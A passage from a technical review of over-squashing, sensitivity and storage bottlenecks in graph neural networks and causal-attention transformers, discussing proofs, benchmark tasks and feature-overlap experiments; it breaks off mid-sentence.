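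The formula gives only an upper bound on v's sensitivity to u, so a low value guarantees that v is insensitive to u, but a high value does not guarantee that v is sensitive. In a ten-layer network, doubling the width d multiplies the bound by 1,024 if the weights stay the same size. In the experiments, wider GCNs solved the task over longer distances on all three graphs. But widening raises the bound for every pair of nodes, so nearby nodes keep their advantage over distant ones. Adding layers is not a remedy either. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the size of the weights, the training signal tends to fade in very deep networks of this kind.

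Researchers use several measures to find where a graph will lose sensitivity. Curvature describes the surroundings of a single connection. It is strongly negative when the connection joins two groups of nodes with no other short path between them. Effective resistance describes a pair of nodes, treating each connection as a one-ohm resistor. A single path of ten connections has a resistance of 10 ohms, and two such paths side by side, as in the ring, have a resistance of 5 ohms. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that, on average and under simplifying assumptions, two nodes with a high effective resistance exchange information poorly however many layers the network has. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026) concludes that width and depth can change how severe over-squashing is, but that the pattern of connections remains the main limitation.

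These proofs assume fixed connection weights. Attention can reduce over-squashing by filtering out irrelevant routes, or worsen it by cutting off useful ones. Barbero and colleagues derived a version of the sensitivity bound for transformers, with learned attention weights in place of the fixed ones.

### Two failures under one name

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *GLSTM*, argue that the meaning of "over-squashing" shifted without researchers noticing. Alon and Yahav had used the term for a lack of storage, but later researchers used it for a lack of sensitivity. Some recent papers still conflate the two. The survey *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) defines over-squashing in a single sentence as both a rapid decay of sensitivity with distance and compression into vectors of fixed size. *NearFormer* (2026) defines it as compression, then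 cites analyses of sensitivity, curvature and resistance to explain it.

Blayney and colleagues propose the terms "sensitivity over-squashing" for when the output at one node barely responds to the input at another, and "capacity over-squashing" for when a node's vector is full. They define storage capacity as the amount of information that a node's vector can hold for later use.

The standard tests do not separate lost sensitivity from full storage. In the ring task, only the source has information to send, and all the nodes along the way start with the same uninformative vector, so their storage does not overfill. Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *Short-Range Oversquashing* that a network of fixed width can solve this task at any distance. Each node needs only two numbers, a flag and a label. The source starts with its flag at 1, and all other nodes start with theirs at 0.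 At every layer, a node next to a flagged node copies that node's flag and label, until the label reaches the target.

Given this proof, an improvement from widening does not show that a network had too little storage. Wider GCNs did better on the ring even though the task never required more storage. Extra width can also strengthen a weak signal or make training easier.

The tree task tests storage capacity and sensitivity at once. A deeper tree has more leaves to store and needs more layers, and sensitivity falls with every layer. Blayney and colleagues compared GCNs on deep binary trees with GCNs on flat trees that had the same number of leaves. Sensitivity fell far faster in the deep trees, so a network that fails on them may lack either storage capacity or sensitivity.

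### Neighbor Associative Recall

To test storage alone, Blayney and colleagues designed a task that needs only two layers, called Neighbor Associative Recall. The graph is a star. A central node has N neighbours around it, plus a short tail made of a blank intermediate node and, beyond it, a query node. The task works as follows:

1. Each of the N neighbours receives a key and a value. The keys are all different, while the values are random and can repeat. The node's input vector is a learned code for the key followed by a learned code for the value.
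2. The query node receives one of the same keys, with zeros in place of a value. The central and intermediate nodes start with zeros only.
3. In the first layer, all N key-value pairs reach the centre. The query gets only as far as the intermediate node.
4. In the second layer, the query reaches the centre, which must output the value that belongs to that key.

With five neighbours, the pairs might be A3, B1, C3, D5 and E2. If the query is D, the right answer is 5. The query reaches the centre one layer after the pairs, so the centre cannot discard the other four pairs when they arrive. In a plain GCN, the neighbours send messages again in the second layer, but those messages cannot depend on the query either, and the network adds them all with equal weight.

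The researchers compared GCNs with a network of their own, gLSTM, in which every node has a matrix as well as a vector. Leaving out some scaling and gating, the matrix stores the pairs as C = Σₙ vₙkₙᵀ, where kₙ and vₙ are the key and value vectors of neighbour n. Multiplying it by a query q gives

Cq = Σₙ (kₙ · q) vₙ.

If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors and q matches one of them, every other term is zero and the memory returns exactly the right value. In a memory of dimension D, at most D keys can be perpendicular. With more than D pairs, some keys must overlap, so a query for one value also returns part of another. This is the same interference that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models.

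The results fitted this account closely. gLSTM had perfect recall until the number of neighbours reached its memory dimension, after which its accuracy declined gradually. The largest GCN began to fail at only eight neighbours.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storage, because the models also differed in how their nodes were connected. The researchers chose the numbers of trainable parameters to favour the GCNs, but a gLSTM matrix memory of dimension 16 holds 256 numbers, while a 64-dimensional GCN vector holds 64. In layer k of gLSTM, each node receives only from nodes exactly k steps away, so the centre gets the pairs in the first layer and only the query node's vector in the second. GCNs did worse with this pattern, so the main comparison tested them without it.

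The experiment suggests that lost sensitivity did not cause the failures. With more than 16 neighbours, the centre's sensitivity to them rose back to its starting level in the GCNs, but accuracy did not recover. In gLSTM, sensitivity generally kept rising after recall had begun to fail. Accuracy instead followed the ratio between the centre's sensitivity to the neighbour with the matching key and its sensitivity to the others. In the GCNs, this ratio dropped to about one just where they began to fail, which means that the query no longer determined which neighbours mattered, even though they still affected the output.

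Blayney and colleagues attribute the GCNs' failure to full storage, but the vectors may not have been short of dimensions. Eight keys and eight values make 64 possible pairs, and some of the GCNs tested had 128 dimensions, enough to give each pair its own perpendicular direction and leave half the dimensions unused. The GCNs' early failure may have as much to do with how they mix the pairs as with how much room they have. Because a GCN adds its inputs before applying the nonlinear function, the centre receives only the total of the keys and the total of the values in the first layer, and both totals would stay the same if two neighbours swapped values. The neighbours can use the first layer to turn their own pairs into distinctive vectors, but then only the second layer remains for matching the sum of those vectors to the query. Adding more layers did not help, since two worked best of the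 depths the researchers tried at a width of 128.

### Full storage in well-connected graphs

Mishayev and colleagues drew a similar distinction using a different task. In their Two-Radius problem, each of n source nodes has an identifier and a label, and each of n target nodes needs the label of the source with the same identifier. Every message passes through one central node, and two layers are enough in principle.

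They prove a lower limit on the width by counting, much as Alon and Yahav did. If the labels are all different, they can be arranged among the n sources in n! ways, and each arrangement requires a different set of answers. The centre is the only link between sources and targets, so its vectors must be able to take at least n! different values. If each number has b bits, the dimensions of these vectors, summed over all layers, must be at least (n/(2b)) log₂(n/2). For 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, this is about 21.

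The trained networks had 256 or 1,024 dimensions, and accuracy still fell as the number of sources grew. The best of the four message-passing types, a graph attention network, reached 90 per cent with 200 sources and 1,024 dimensions, but its training was slow and delicate. A transformer that ignored the graph and let every node attend to every other scored 100 per cent throughout. As the GCN's accuracy fell, its gradients shrank only slightly and the vectors of different targets did not become alike, which rules out vanishing gradients and over-smoothing as the main cause.

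The minimum width of 21 is far below the 1,024 used in the experiments, but it assumes that a network can use every bit of every number. The experiments had ten possible labels, so 200 sources make 2,000 combinations of identifier and label. Giving each combination its own direction would take about 2,000 dimensions, more than even the wider networks had. Mishayev and colleagues suspect that it is also difficult to map a large, unordered set of vectors into one vector without badly distorting the set.

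They also tried adding more central nodes. This gives the messages more routes, but the central nodes all start out the same and have the same neighbours, so they always end up with identical vectors, and five, ten or twenty of them store no more than one would. With 100 sources, a GCN did slightly worse with the extra nodes. More routes relieve a storage problem only if they can carry different information, as attention heads with separate weights can.

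The usual measures don't detect this bottleneck because they depend only on the graph's structure, not on how much information has to cross it. However many sources there are, the effective resistance between a source and its target is 2 and the curvature of every connection is zero. The Cheeger constant, which is low when only a few connections join two large parts of a graph, stays at 1.

### Objections to the concept

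Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, want researchers to replace the word over-squashing with two terms for different causes. A topological bottleneck is a narrow passage in the graph. A computational bottleneck is a large number of messages feeding into one node, with a source counted once for each route to that node. A square grid has no narrow passages, but the number of messages feeding into a node grows quickly with each layer. A node with many neighbours has a computational bottleneck after a single layer. Adding connections to widen a narrow passage can worsen the computational bottleneck, because each new connection brings more messages.

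Blayney and colleagues accept that the word "over-squashing" has hidden these differences, but would keep it as an umbrella term. They think it is more useful to classify the problem by how the network fails, since a narrow passage can only do harm through the messages a node receives. Their classification is also better for studying crowding, because more messages don't necessarily mean more features. In the ring task, for example, the number of messages grows exponentially while the information to be stored stays the same.

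A more basic objection is that over-squashing hardly matters in practice. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, argue that on real tasks the relevant information usually lies within a few steps of the node that needs it. Where a node does depend on many others, they expect it can usually process them in separate groups rather than jointly. They tested three methods of changing a graph's connections on common benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy. They also checked whether two measures of curvature predicted accuracy, and found no dataset, out of ten, where both did so significantly in the expected direction.

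This is good evidence that narrow passages do not limit accuracy on these benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about storage, because the Two-Radius problem shows that a node can be overloaded even when the graph's curvature gives no sign of it. Results also vary across real datasets. On a set of about 130,000 molecules, Alon and Yahav found that doubling the width reduced errors by 5.5 per cent, while connecting all the atoms to one another in the last layer reduced them by 42 per cent.

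The claim about separate groups matters more for crowding than the benchmark results. If a node can process its sources a few at a time, it never has to hold all their features at once, so a bottleneck won't necessarily overfill it.

### What each failure predicts for crowding

When sensitivity is lost, the receiving vector holds fewer features or holds some only faintly, but neither change brings two feature directions closer together. Lost sensitivity could do so indirectly, because a feature that barely arrives has little influence on the network's error, so training would do little to keep its direction away from the others. None of these experiments tests this. The large body of theory on sensitivity, curvature and resistance therefore supports only the first step of the routing explanation, that routes can be constricted.

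Full storage does predict crowding, most clearly in gLSTM, whose keys have to overlap once there are more pairs than memory dimensions. But this is a shortage of width at one node, which fits the milder reading of the routing explanation. gLSTM's results show that a larger memory moves the point of failure.

The GCNs that failed at eight neighbours come closer to supporting the bolder reading, that features overlap even when dimensions are free. However, Blayney and colleagues measured accuracy and sensitivity, not the angles between feature directions. Losing track of which value belongs to which key is also different from crowding, because a vector could represent every key and every value in perpendicular directions without encoding how they were paired.

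Blayney and colleagues know of no mathematical basis for the capacity problem comparable to the analysis of sensitivity. The counting arguments apply to particular tasks and give only a minimum width, which is usually far below what trained networks need. They do not predict which features will overlap.

How far this applies to transformers depends on when they have to store information. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) notes that bottlenecks within a few layers are particularly relevant to long-context language models. In Neighbor Associative Recall, the centre has to store every pair because the query comes too late for it to select the relevant one. A transformer can often avoid this by leaving information at earlier tokens until the query is known. Storage should be under the most pressure where a model has to gather information at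 one position before later tokens reveal which part they need.

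## Causal attention: what the theory proves and what was measured

In a transformer with a causal mask, every token can reach every later token in a single step, whereas in most graph networks information has to pass along a chain of neighbours. Any bottleneck must therefore come from the averaging inside each attention head or from the number of tokens that feed into the last position. Researchers have proved results about both and tested language models on tasks where those results predict errors.

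### Attention as a learned graph

The attention weights of one head form a square matrix A, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source. The causal mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero, and the softmax makes each row sum to one. For three tokens, the rows might be (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). In this example, the third token draws 20 per cent of its average from the first. Each nonzero entry is a connection in a directed graph.

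Arroyo and colleagues call this matrix a learned adjacency matrix, by analogy with the table of connections in a graph network. Each head in each layer has its own matrix, which changes with the text. In their survey, they use "width" to mean the length of the sequence, not the number of dimensions.

Averaging discards some information, no matter how wide the vectors are. Barbero and colleagues give the example of the strings 10 and 1100. Without a causal mask or any information about position, a transformer computes the same vectors for both, because averaging preserves the proportion of ones, which is half in each string, but not their count.

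### Two sequences that become indistinguishable

Masks and position information remove this problem for short strings. Barbero and colleagues' theorem on representational collapse predicts a similar loss for long ones. As a sequence grows, its final vector becomes arbitrarily close to that of the same sequence with an extra copy of the last token. The proof assumes that the token vectors are bounded and that the effect of position on the attention scores fades to zero with distance.

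Both sequences end in the same token, so the last position starts from the same vector in each. The heads add slightly different averages to it because the longer sequence has one extra token. As the sequences get longer, that token's share of the attention weight shrinks toward zero, and the weights on the other tokens hardly change. So in long sequences the two vectors are almost equal after the first layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

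In a single attention head that weights all tokens equally, adding another copy of the last token to a varied sequence of 60 tokens moves the average by 1/61, or 1.6 per cent, of the gap between that token and the old average. If the 60 tokens are instead a ten-token prompt followed by 50 copies of one digit, the average is already close to that digit, and another copy moves it by only 10/(60 × 61), or 0.27 per cent, of the gap between the digit and the prompt's average. Rounding errors in bfloat16, a common number format for language models, can reach about 0.4 per cent.

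The proof requires the repeated token. If two long sequences differ only in their last token, as in Lee's description of collapse, their last positions start from different vectors and the residual stream carries the difference forward. Barbero and colleagues note that the vectors then need not converge.

The assumption about position is also a weak point. Most leading models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Barbero and colleagues concede that RoPE's effect does not always fade with distance, so the theorem may not strictly cover these models. They did find convergence with all four position schemes they simulated, but they simulated only a single untrained layer with random queries and keys.

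### Counting the paths to the last token

Barbero and colleagues also limit how sensitive the last token's final vector, yₙ, can be to the input vector of token i:

‖∂yₙ/∂vᵢ‖ ≤ C × (the sum, over all paths from i to n, of the product of the weights along the path).

A path takes one step per layer, either staying at the same position or moving to a later one. A step from token j to token k has weight Aₖⱼ/β. If j and k are the same, the weight increases by 1 because the residual stream carries each vector forward. The constants β and C stand in for normalisation and the MLPs.

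With five tokens and three layers, a path from the first token to the last has two intermediate positions, and the second cannot be earlier than the first. This allows 15 paths. The second, third, fourth and fifth tokens have ten, six, three and one paths to the last token. Earlier tokens have more paths because more positions come after them and can pass their information on. In a model with 32 layers, the last token has one path and the token before it has 32.

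But a path matters only in proportion to its weight. The table gives each token's share of the total weight when every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. In the third column, each layer replaces a vector with the head's average. In the fourth, each layer mixes the old vector and the average equally.

| Input token | Paths to the last position | Share, average only | Share, half kept |
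|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% | 22% |

The last token has only one path, but that path is strong when the model keeps half of each vector. Position 5 then retains 0.6 of its vector in each layer, 0.5 directly and 0.1 by attending to itself, which leaves about 0.22 (0.6³) after three layers. The middle tokens have few paths, and those paths are weak. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the same U-shaped pattern mathematically. Barbero and colleagues had instead attributed the influence of late tokens to a preference for recent text that models learn in training.

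As layers are added, the output depends increasingly on the first token. Barbero and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions including identical attention weights in every layer, the output eventually depends on the first token alone. The proof concerns the number of layers, although Arroyo and colleagues describe the result as an effect of longer context.

Real models stay well short of this limit. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove that the outcome depends on how much attention adds relative to what the residual stream keeps, summed over all layers. Later tokens retain some influence if this sum is finite, but the first token dominates if it is infinite.

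The researchers also compared path calculations with measurements on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each position in texts of 256 tokens, they measured how much a small change to the input vector altered the probability of the predicted next token. Calculations without the residual stream placed nearly all the influence on the first token. To match the measurements, that influence would have to move by an average of 62 per cent of the sequence length. Including a residual stream that kept a fixed half of each vector barely reduced this error in models this deep. Using the proportions measured in each layer reduced it to 9 per cent. Path calculations that use measured proportions therefore predict the average influence of a position well, but not which tokens matter in a particular text.

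Some of the imbalance depends on where the output is read. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) extends the path bound to models that average the final vectors of all positions, as some models for comparing texts do. Late tokens are at an even greater disadvantage in these models because they can influence only the few positions that follow them.

### The tests on Gemini and Gemma

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 on strings of ones with a single zero. When the zero came last and they asked for the last digit, the model began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. Gemini also miscounted long runs of ones, often answering 100 whatever the true number was.

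Barbero and colleagues attribute the difference between first and last digits to the number of paths, but other explanations also fit the results. In their standard prompt, the question followed the string, so the zero was not the last token and had many paths to the position that produced the answer. Accuracy improved considerably when they added a hint that the digit was "not necessarily a 1". The hint contained no information about the string, so the zero must still have been available to the model in at least some of the cases it had got wrong. This suggests that Gemini had trouble selecting the right digit rather than retaining it.

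The evidence for collapse comes from Gemma 7B, a smaller model whose internal vectors can be inspected. Barbero and colleagues gave it pairs of strings that differed by one extra digit and compared the final-layer vectors. When the strings were all ones, the difference had shrunk nearly to the limit of the number format's precision by about 50 digits. With random digits it shrank more slowly, as the calculation with equal weights suggests. When they put a comma after every third digit, the vectors stayed well apart.

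Ordinary text shows no such collapse. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token vector if the model starts from random weights, is trained by gradient descent and computes with exact numbers. The researchers also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical. In GPT-2, the smallest distance between the vectors of different prompts rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off. Rounding the weights of several larger models to four bits produced no identical vectors either.

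This is consistent with the collapse theorem, which allows the vectors to remain different while the gap between them shrinks below any given size. But it limits the practical problem to unusual inputs, mainly long runs of the same token.

### Copying and counting in 2026

Newer models still make errors on such inputs. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs far shorter than their context limits, and their accuracy often fell well below 50 per cent on longer ones. The researchers also repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000 and flipped some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately as more blocks were left intact.

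Guo, Yang and colleagues found the same contrast in *Copying Under Repetition* (October 2026). Leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of a single letter, either stopping early or carrying on far too long. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports the lengths at which two models began to fail when copying repeated items into a tool call. One was exact up to 420 items and then left out whole blocks, while the other was exact up to 448 and then duplicated whole blocks.

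Long inputs can cause errors even when they contain little repetition. According to *SepSeq* (2026), Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, correctly copied every list of up to 256 random decimal numbers, 14 per cent of lists of 257 to 512, and none of the longer lists. All these tests require the model to produce a whole string, which is harder than naming one digit, so they don't show whether the newer models would pass the 2024 test.

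The likely cause is how models locate the next token to copy. Wen and colleagues argue that a model copies by finding an earlier passage that matches what it has just written and repeating the token that followed it. In a repetitive string, many passages match. They trained small transformers with a position scheme that arranges text in rows and columns, so that each symbol sits directly below its original. With this scheme, one-layer models copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in training.

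Guo and colleagues prove that extra width cannot solve the problem in models where position affects only the attention scores and, beyond some distance, affects them all equally. The proof relies on rounding. If a computer keeps adding the same number to a running total, the total eventually becomes so large that rounding cancels each further addition. With p-bit numbers, this takes at most 2ᵖ additions. Once it has happened in every layer, another repeated token doesn't change the output, so a model that has correctly produced a long run of the same letter never stops repeating it. For a model with 32 layers, 8-bit numbers and no position information, the proof applies after 8,192 repetitions. It does not cover RoPE, although small models that the researchers trained with RoPE also failed on long runs.

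They also built a narrow two-layer transformer that avoids the problem. It stores each token's distance from the start of the string as its remainders when divided by several small primes. Position 1,000 has the remainders 0, 6, 10 and 12 for the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, while position 1,001 has 1, 0, 0 and 0. These four primes distinguish 5,005 positions, and models trained with them copied almost perfectly up to about that length.

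When a model counts incorrectly, it may still represent the correct count internally. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examines Llama-3.2 on lists of repeated words. A linear probe could read the correct count from the layer where the wrong answer formed, and an MLP produced the same wrong answer regardless of the list's length. Replacing spaces with commas corrected the output of some models. Commas may therefore help in more than one way, since in Gemma they kept vectors apart, whereas here the count had not been lost.

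### Runways

Information from a token can also reach later positions indirectly, through the tokens in between. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the set of indirect paths between two tokens their runway. In the example with five tokens and three layers, three of the first token's 15 paths go straight to the last position, one in each layer. The other 12 pass through at least one of tokens 2, 3 and 4.

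Lee and Clark extend the path bound to any two positions and any two layers. For a source s and a destination d that is r layers further on,

‖∂h_d/∂h_s‖ ≤ Cʳ · (Π(I + A))_ds.

The product runs over the attention matrices of the r layers, and I represents the residual stream. Separating out the last layer shows that the destination token has little control over the information it receives. Its attention weights determine how much it receives from each intermediate token, but that token's vector already mixes its own information with information from earlier tokens.

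Lee and Clark conclude that the destination cannot isolate the source's contribution. This is too strong, because a head reads a projection of the source vector, which can leave out unwanted directions as long as the wanted features do not share them. Runways may therefore favor keeping features apart during training, the opposite of what the routing explanation predicts.

Lee and Clark's main result concerns influence that all tokens share. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a distinctive part, a shared part δ and a small remainder. With a fixed query, δ adds the same number to every attention score. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 7 and 6. δ therefore does not affect the weights. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted average contains W_V δ in full. They call the resulting build-up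 of redundant information a runway cascade, and propose a change to the attention weights to counter it.

The algebra is correct, but it describes a simplified head. If the receiving token also contains δ, its query changes and the weights can change too. Under RoPE, which Lee and Clark's models use, a shared part changes each score by an amount that depends on distance. A head can also learn a W_V that removes δ. Lee and Clark acknowledge that MLPs and normalisation, which their proof omits, add further complications.

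A shared component can also make features look crowded when they are not. Adding the same long vector to perpendicular directions makes them nearly parallel, as in Garg and colleagues' construction. If a researcher estimated each feature's direction by averaging the vectors of tokens that have the feature, the estimated directions would have high cosine similarity. Subtracting the overall average first would remove this effect.

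### From paths to feature directions

None of these theorems is about the angle between two features. Two inputs can have nearly identical vectors, as inputs with 50 and 51 ones do in Gemma, while the feature directions stay perpendicular. Nikolaou and colleagues take their result to mean that the last vector faithfully encodes the entire prompt, but a vector can be unique to its prompt even if its features overlap heavily. Their method for recovering prompts uses the vectors from every position, so it does not establish how much information the last vector holds in practice.

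As in graph networks, a low path bound guarantees low sensitivity, but sensitivity can also be low when the bound is high. The bounds also treat the attention weights as fixed, and *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) objects that this neglects the queries and keys. For example, the word "last" in a question about a string of digits adds little to the content of the answer, but it determines which digit the heads should fetch. A bound that leaves out this effect can underestimate a token's influence. The close match that Herasimchyk and colleagues found suggests that the omission matters little for the average over many texts. It may still matter for crowding, which depends on which features share a particular vector.

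A more direct reason why many paths need not produce a full vector is that each head's attention weights sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens delivers each one's features at a hundredth of their strength. If a later layer uses one of those features, it must amplify the interference from the other 99 along with it, so reading the feature is no easier than if all 100 had arrived at full strength. But if the head concentrates on the one token that matters, it delivers only that token's features. Whether causal attention overloads a position therefore depends on how selective the heads are, which the theorems do not determine.

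### Preparing for questions not yet asked

The causal mask gives a stronger argument for crowding, because it prevents later tokens from changing the vectors of earlier ones. When a document comes before a question, the document's vectors can't depend on the question. After "Ana moved from Lyon to Oslo in 2019", someone might ask who moved, where from, where to or when. The sentence's vectors must together keep all four facts, although a single question may need only one. If the question came first, the model could discard the facts it didn't need.

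Each vector also has two uses, helping to predict the next token and supplying information to later positions, and both add to the number of features a position has to hold. Lee and Clark cite evidence from Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) that language models may store information in advance for later tokens, called pre-caching.

The same architecture removes the much larger load of fitting everything the model may need later into a fixed-size state. A recurrent network with a state of 4,096 numbers has only those numbers for storage, whether it has read ten tokens or 10,000. A transformer of the same width keeps a vector for every position, or about 41 million numbers per layer for 10,000 tokens, and its attention heads can read any of these vectors when they are needed.

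A transformer can avoid the storage problem in Neighbor Associative Recall because each extra key-value pair also adds a position where it can be stored. Preparing for unseen questions can therefore increase the load on each position without making that load grow with the length of the text.

The exception is a model that gathers many tokens into one vector too early, for instance by summarising a paragraph at its final full stop. Models might do this because later layers can use a summary more easily than scattered facts. How often they do it has to be measured.

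In their 2024 tests, Barbero and colleagues also put the question before the string of digits, and Gemini still failed on long strings. Not knowing the question in advance therefore cannot have been the main cause of those errors. But a string of ones with a single zero contains almost nothing to store, so the test is only weak evidence about richer text.

A better experiment would use documents full of separate facts and vary whether the question comes before or after them. An experimenter could change the order of the prompt in a trained model to test whether more features are active at each position when the question comes last. This would be a poor test of whether the feature directions are closer together, because the model's weights largely determine those directions and would stay the same. Testing that would require training two models of equal width, one that always sees the question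 first and one that always sees it last, and comparing the angles between the same features in each.

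## Experiments on graph networks with dimensions to spare

Few studies of bottlenecks measure the angles between features. Pertl and colleagues measured them in small graph networks that had more channels than features, using two artificial tasks whose relevant features they knew in advance. They found that the features overlapped heavily, though the details of the experiments suggest causes other than a bottleneck.

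### Recognising cycles from the number of neighbours

In the first task, CONJUNCTION, the network has to decide whether a graph contains both a triangle and a hexagon, and whether it contains both a square and a pentagon. These shapes are cycles, or closed rings of nodes. Each node starts with only its degree, the number of neighbours it has, and the network has to work out the shapes by passing messages.

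The researchers built 3,000 graphs for training and 1,000 for testing. A quarter contain only triangles and hexagons, a quarter only squares and pentagons, and a quarter all four shapes. The rest contain a pair of shapes for which both answers are no, such as triangles and squares. Cycles never share nodes. One node in each cycle, the anchor, may have short side branches, and short paths link the anchors in a chain.

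The task would be impossible without the anchors. When every node has two neighbours, message passing gives every node the same vector, so it cannot distinguish two separate triangles from one hexagon, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains. Anchors have at least three neighbours, which gives the other nodes a reference point.

Pertl and colleagues trained the GCN, the graph attention network (GAT) and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the sum through a small MLP. Each network had three layers of 16 channels. After the last layer, mean pooling averaged the vectors of all the nodes into one vector for the graph, and the network computed its two answers from that vector. They trained each type 250 times, starting from different random weights.

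They then fitted four linear probes before pooling, one per cycle length, to predict whether a node belongs to a cycle of that length. Four more probes, fitted after pooling, predict whether the graph contains such a cycle. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the probe directions nearly coincided, meaning an absolute cosine above 0.9.

| Network | Pooling | Nodes: at least one pair | Nodes: all pairs | Graphs: at least one pair |
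|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |

Many of the networks with such overlap still classified the graphs accurately.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each channel instead of the average. If one channel responds to both triangles and hexagons, the maximum records only the stronger response, so it cannot show whether both shapes are present. Pertl and colleagues argue that this pushes the network to give different shapes different channels. At node level, overlap fell for all three types of network, but the drops of one and three percentage points for GAT and GIN could be chance. At graph level, overlap halved in GCN, hardly changed in GAT and rose from 1.1 to 9.2 per cent in GIN,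 a rise that the argument about channels doesn't explain.

### Changing the width

The second task, PAIRWISE, removes differences in graph structure. Every graph is a chain of 20 nodes. One node in ten, on average, has no type, and the rest each have one of 16 types. For each type, the network must report whether any two adjacent nodes share it. On average, about one of the 16 answers is yes. The networks had two hidden layers. The first had 16 channels, and the researchers varied the width of the second, with 16 training runs.

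As the second layer widened, overlap fell, rose near 16 channels and then fell again. The pattern appeared in all three types of network, and was stronger in the node vectors than in the graph vectors. Pertl and colleagues suggest that a network can use extra width either to spread its existing features further apart or to learn new ones. Near 16 channels, on their account, it mostly learns new features, so overlap rises until it has learned nearly all the features it will learn. This fits the timing of the peak, which typically came when the number of learned features stopped growing and the test error levelled off.

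At large widths, the 16 classes were almost perpendicular in the graph vectors, while features in the node vectors often overlapped about as much as random directions, or more. But 16 channels may not be ample for a node. The researchers probed for each node's own type and its neighbours' types, up to 32 features in all, so message passing doubles the number of features a node may hold. This fits the milder reading of the routing explanation, although a chain has no point where many routes converge.

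The researchers also changed how nodes combine messages. A power mean with exponent p is an ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. With p = 4, a node whose value is twice another's receives a training signal eight times as strong, whereas with an average both receive the same signal. Using a larger p in the last message-passing layer reliably reduced the number of features per effective axis in the node vectors. This is the closest the study comes to an intervention on routing, because the graph and the width stay the same. However, it only changes how messages mix, and the number that have to pass through one place stays the same.

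### Runs that stayed in too few dimensions

On PAIRWISE, with 16 channels, Pertl and colleagues counted how many dimensions the graph vectors occupied, ignoring any whose singular value was less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. The count rose to the full 16 in some runs but stayed lower in others, sometimes far below the number of classes the network had learned, so the classes had to share dimensions. Small singular values occasionally grew briefly and then shrank back.

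The researchers give two reasons. First, ReLU can switch a channel off permanently. If a channel's value just before the last ReLU is negative for every graph, its output is always zero and the dimension is lost. Replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, left far fewer dead channels.

Second, the training loss is lower when class directions point away from one another. Three classes in a plane can lie 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. If one of these unit-length directions tilts into an unused third dimension until its component along the new axis is 0.5, its cosine with the other two becomes −0.43. This raises the loss, so training pushes the direction back into the plane unless the new dimension improves accuracy enough to outweigh the increase. Sixteen classes need only eight dimensions to avoid an acute angle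 between any two, so a network can end up using far fewer dimensions than it has.

Low-rank runs were more common in GIN than in GCN, which has no ReLU after its last round of messages. They were also more common with narrower last layers and with more features to learn. These last two patterns follow partly from the definition, because a run counts as low-rank when it has fewer dimensions than learned features, so a layer with fewer channels than learned features always qualifies.

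Features overlap here even though the network nominally has more dimensions than it needs. However, the proposed causes are the activation function and the loss, neither of which depends on how information travels through the graph.

### Whether a bottleneck was responsible

Pertl and colleagues call their CONJUNCTION result topology-induced superposition, and Ivanov and colleagues describe it as topology-induced mixing. However, all the networks were given graphs generated in the same way, and the study did not vary a bottleneck or measure over-squashing.

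The recipe also doesn't create much of a bottleneck for the node-level features. The narrowest connections are the paths between anchors, but the information within a node's own cycle is enough to determine which shape it belongs to. The amount of information is also small. A hexagon node opposite its anchor has six nodes within three steps, counting itself. Each starts with one number, and six numbers fit easily into 16 channels.

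Pooling combines the vectors of all the nodes into one vector of the same width, so if a bottleneck caused the overlap, there should be more of it after pooling than before. There was less in every condition. With mean pooling, the share of GIN runs with an overlapping pair fell from 44.4 per cent at the nodes to 1.1 per cent in the graph vectors. The comparison is imperfect, since the two sets of probes detect different things and the training loss acts more directly on the graph vectors. Even so, it counts against the simplest version of the routing explanation.

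The researchers' own explanation is that detectors for different cycles reuse the same short walks, which are sequences of steps from node to node. If one ignores the nonlinear functions, the node vectors after three layers are

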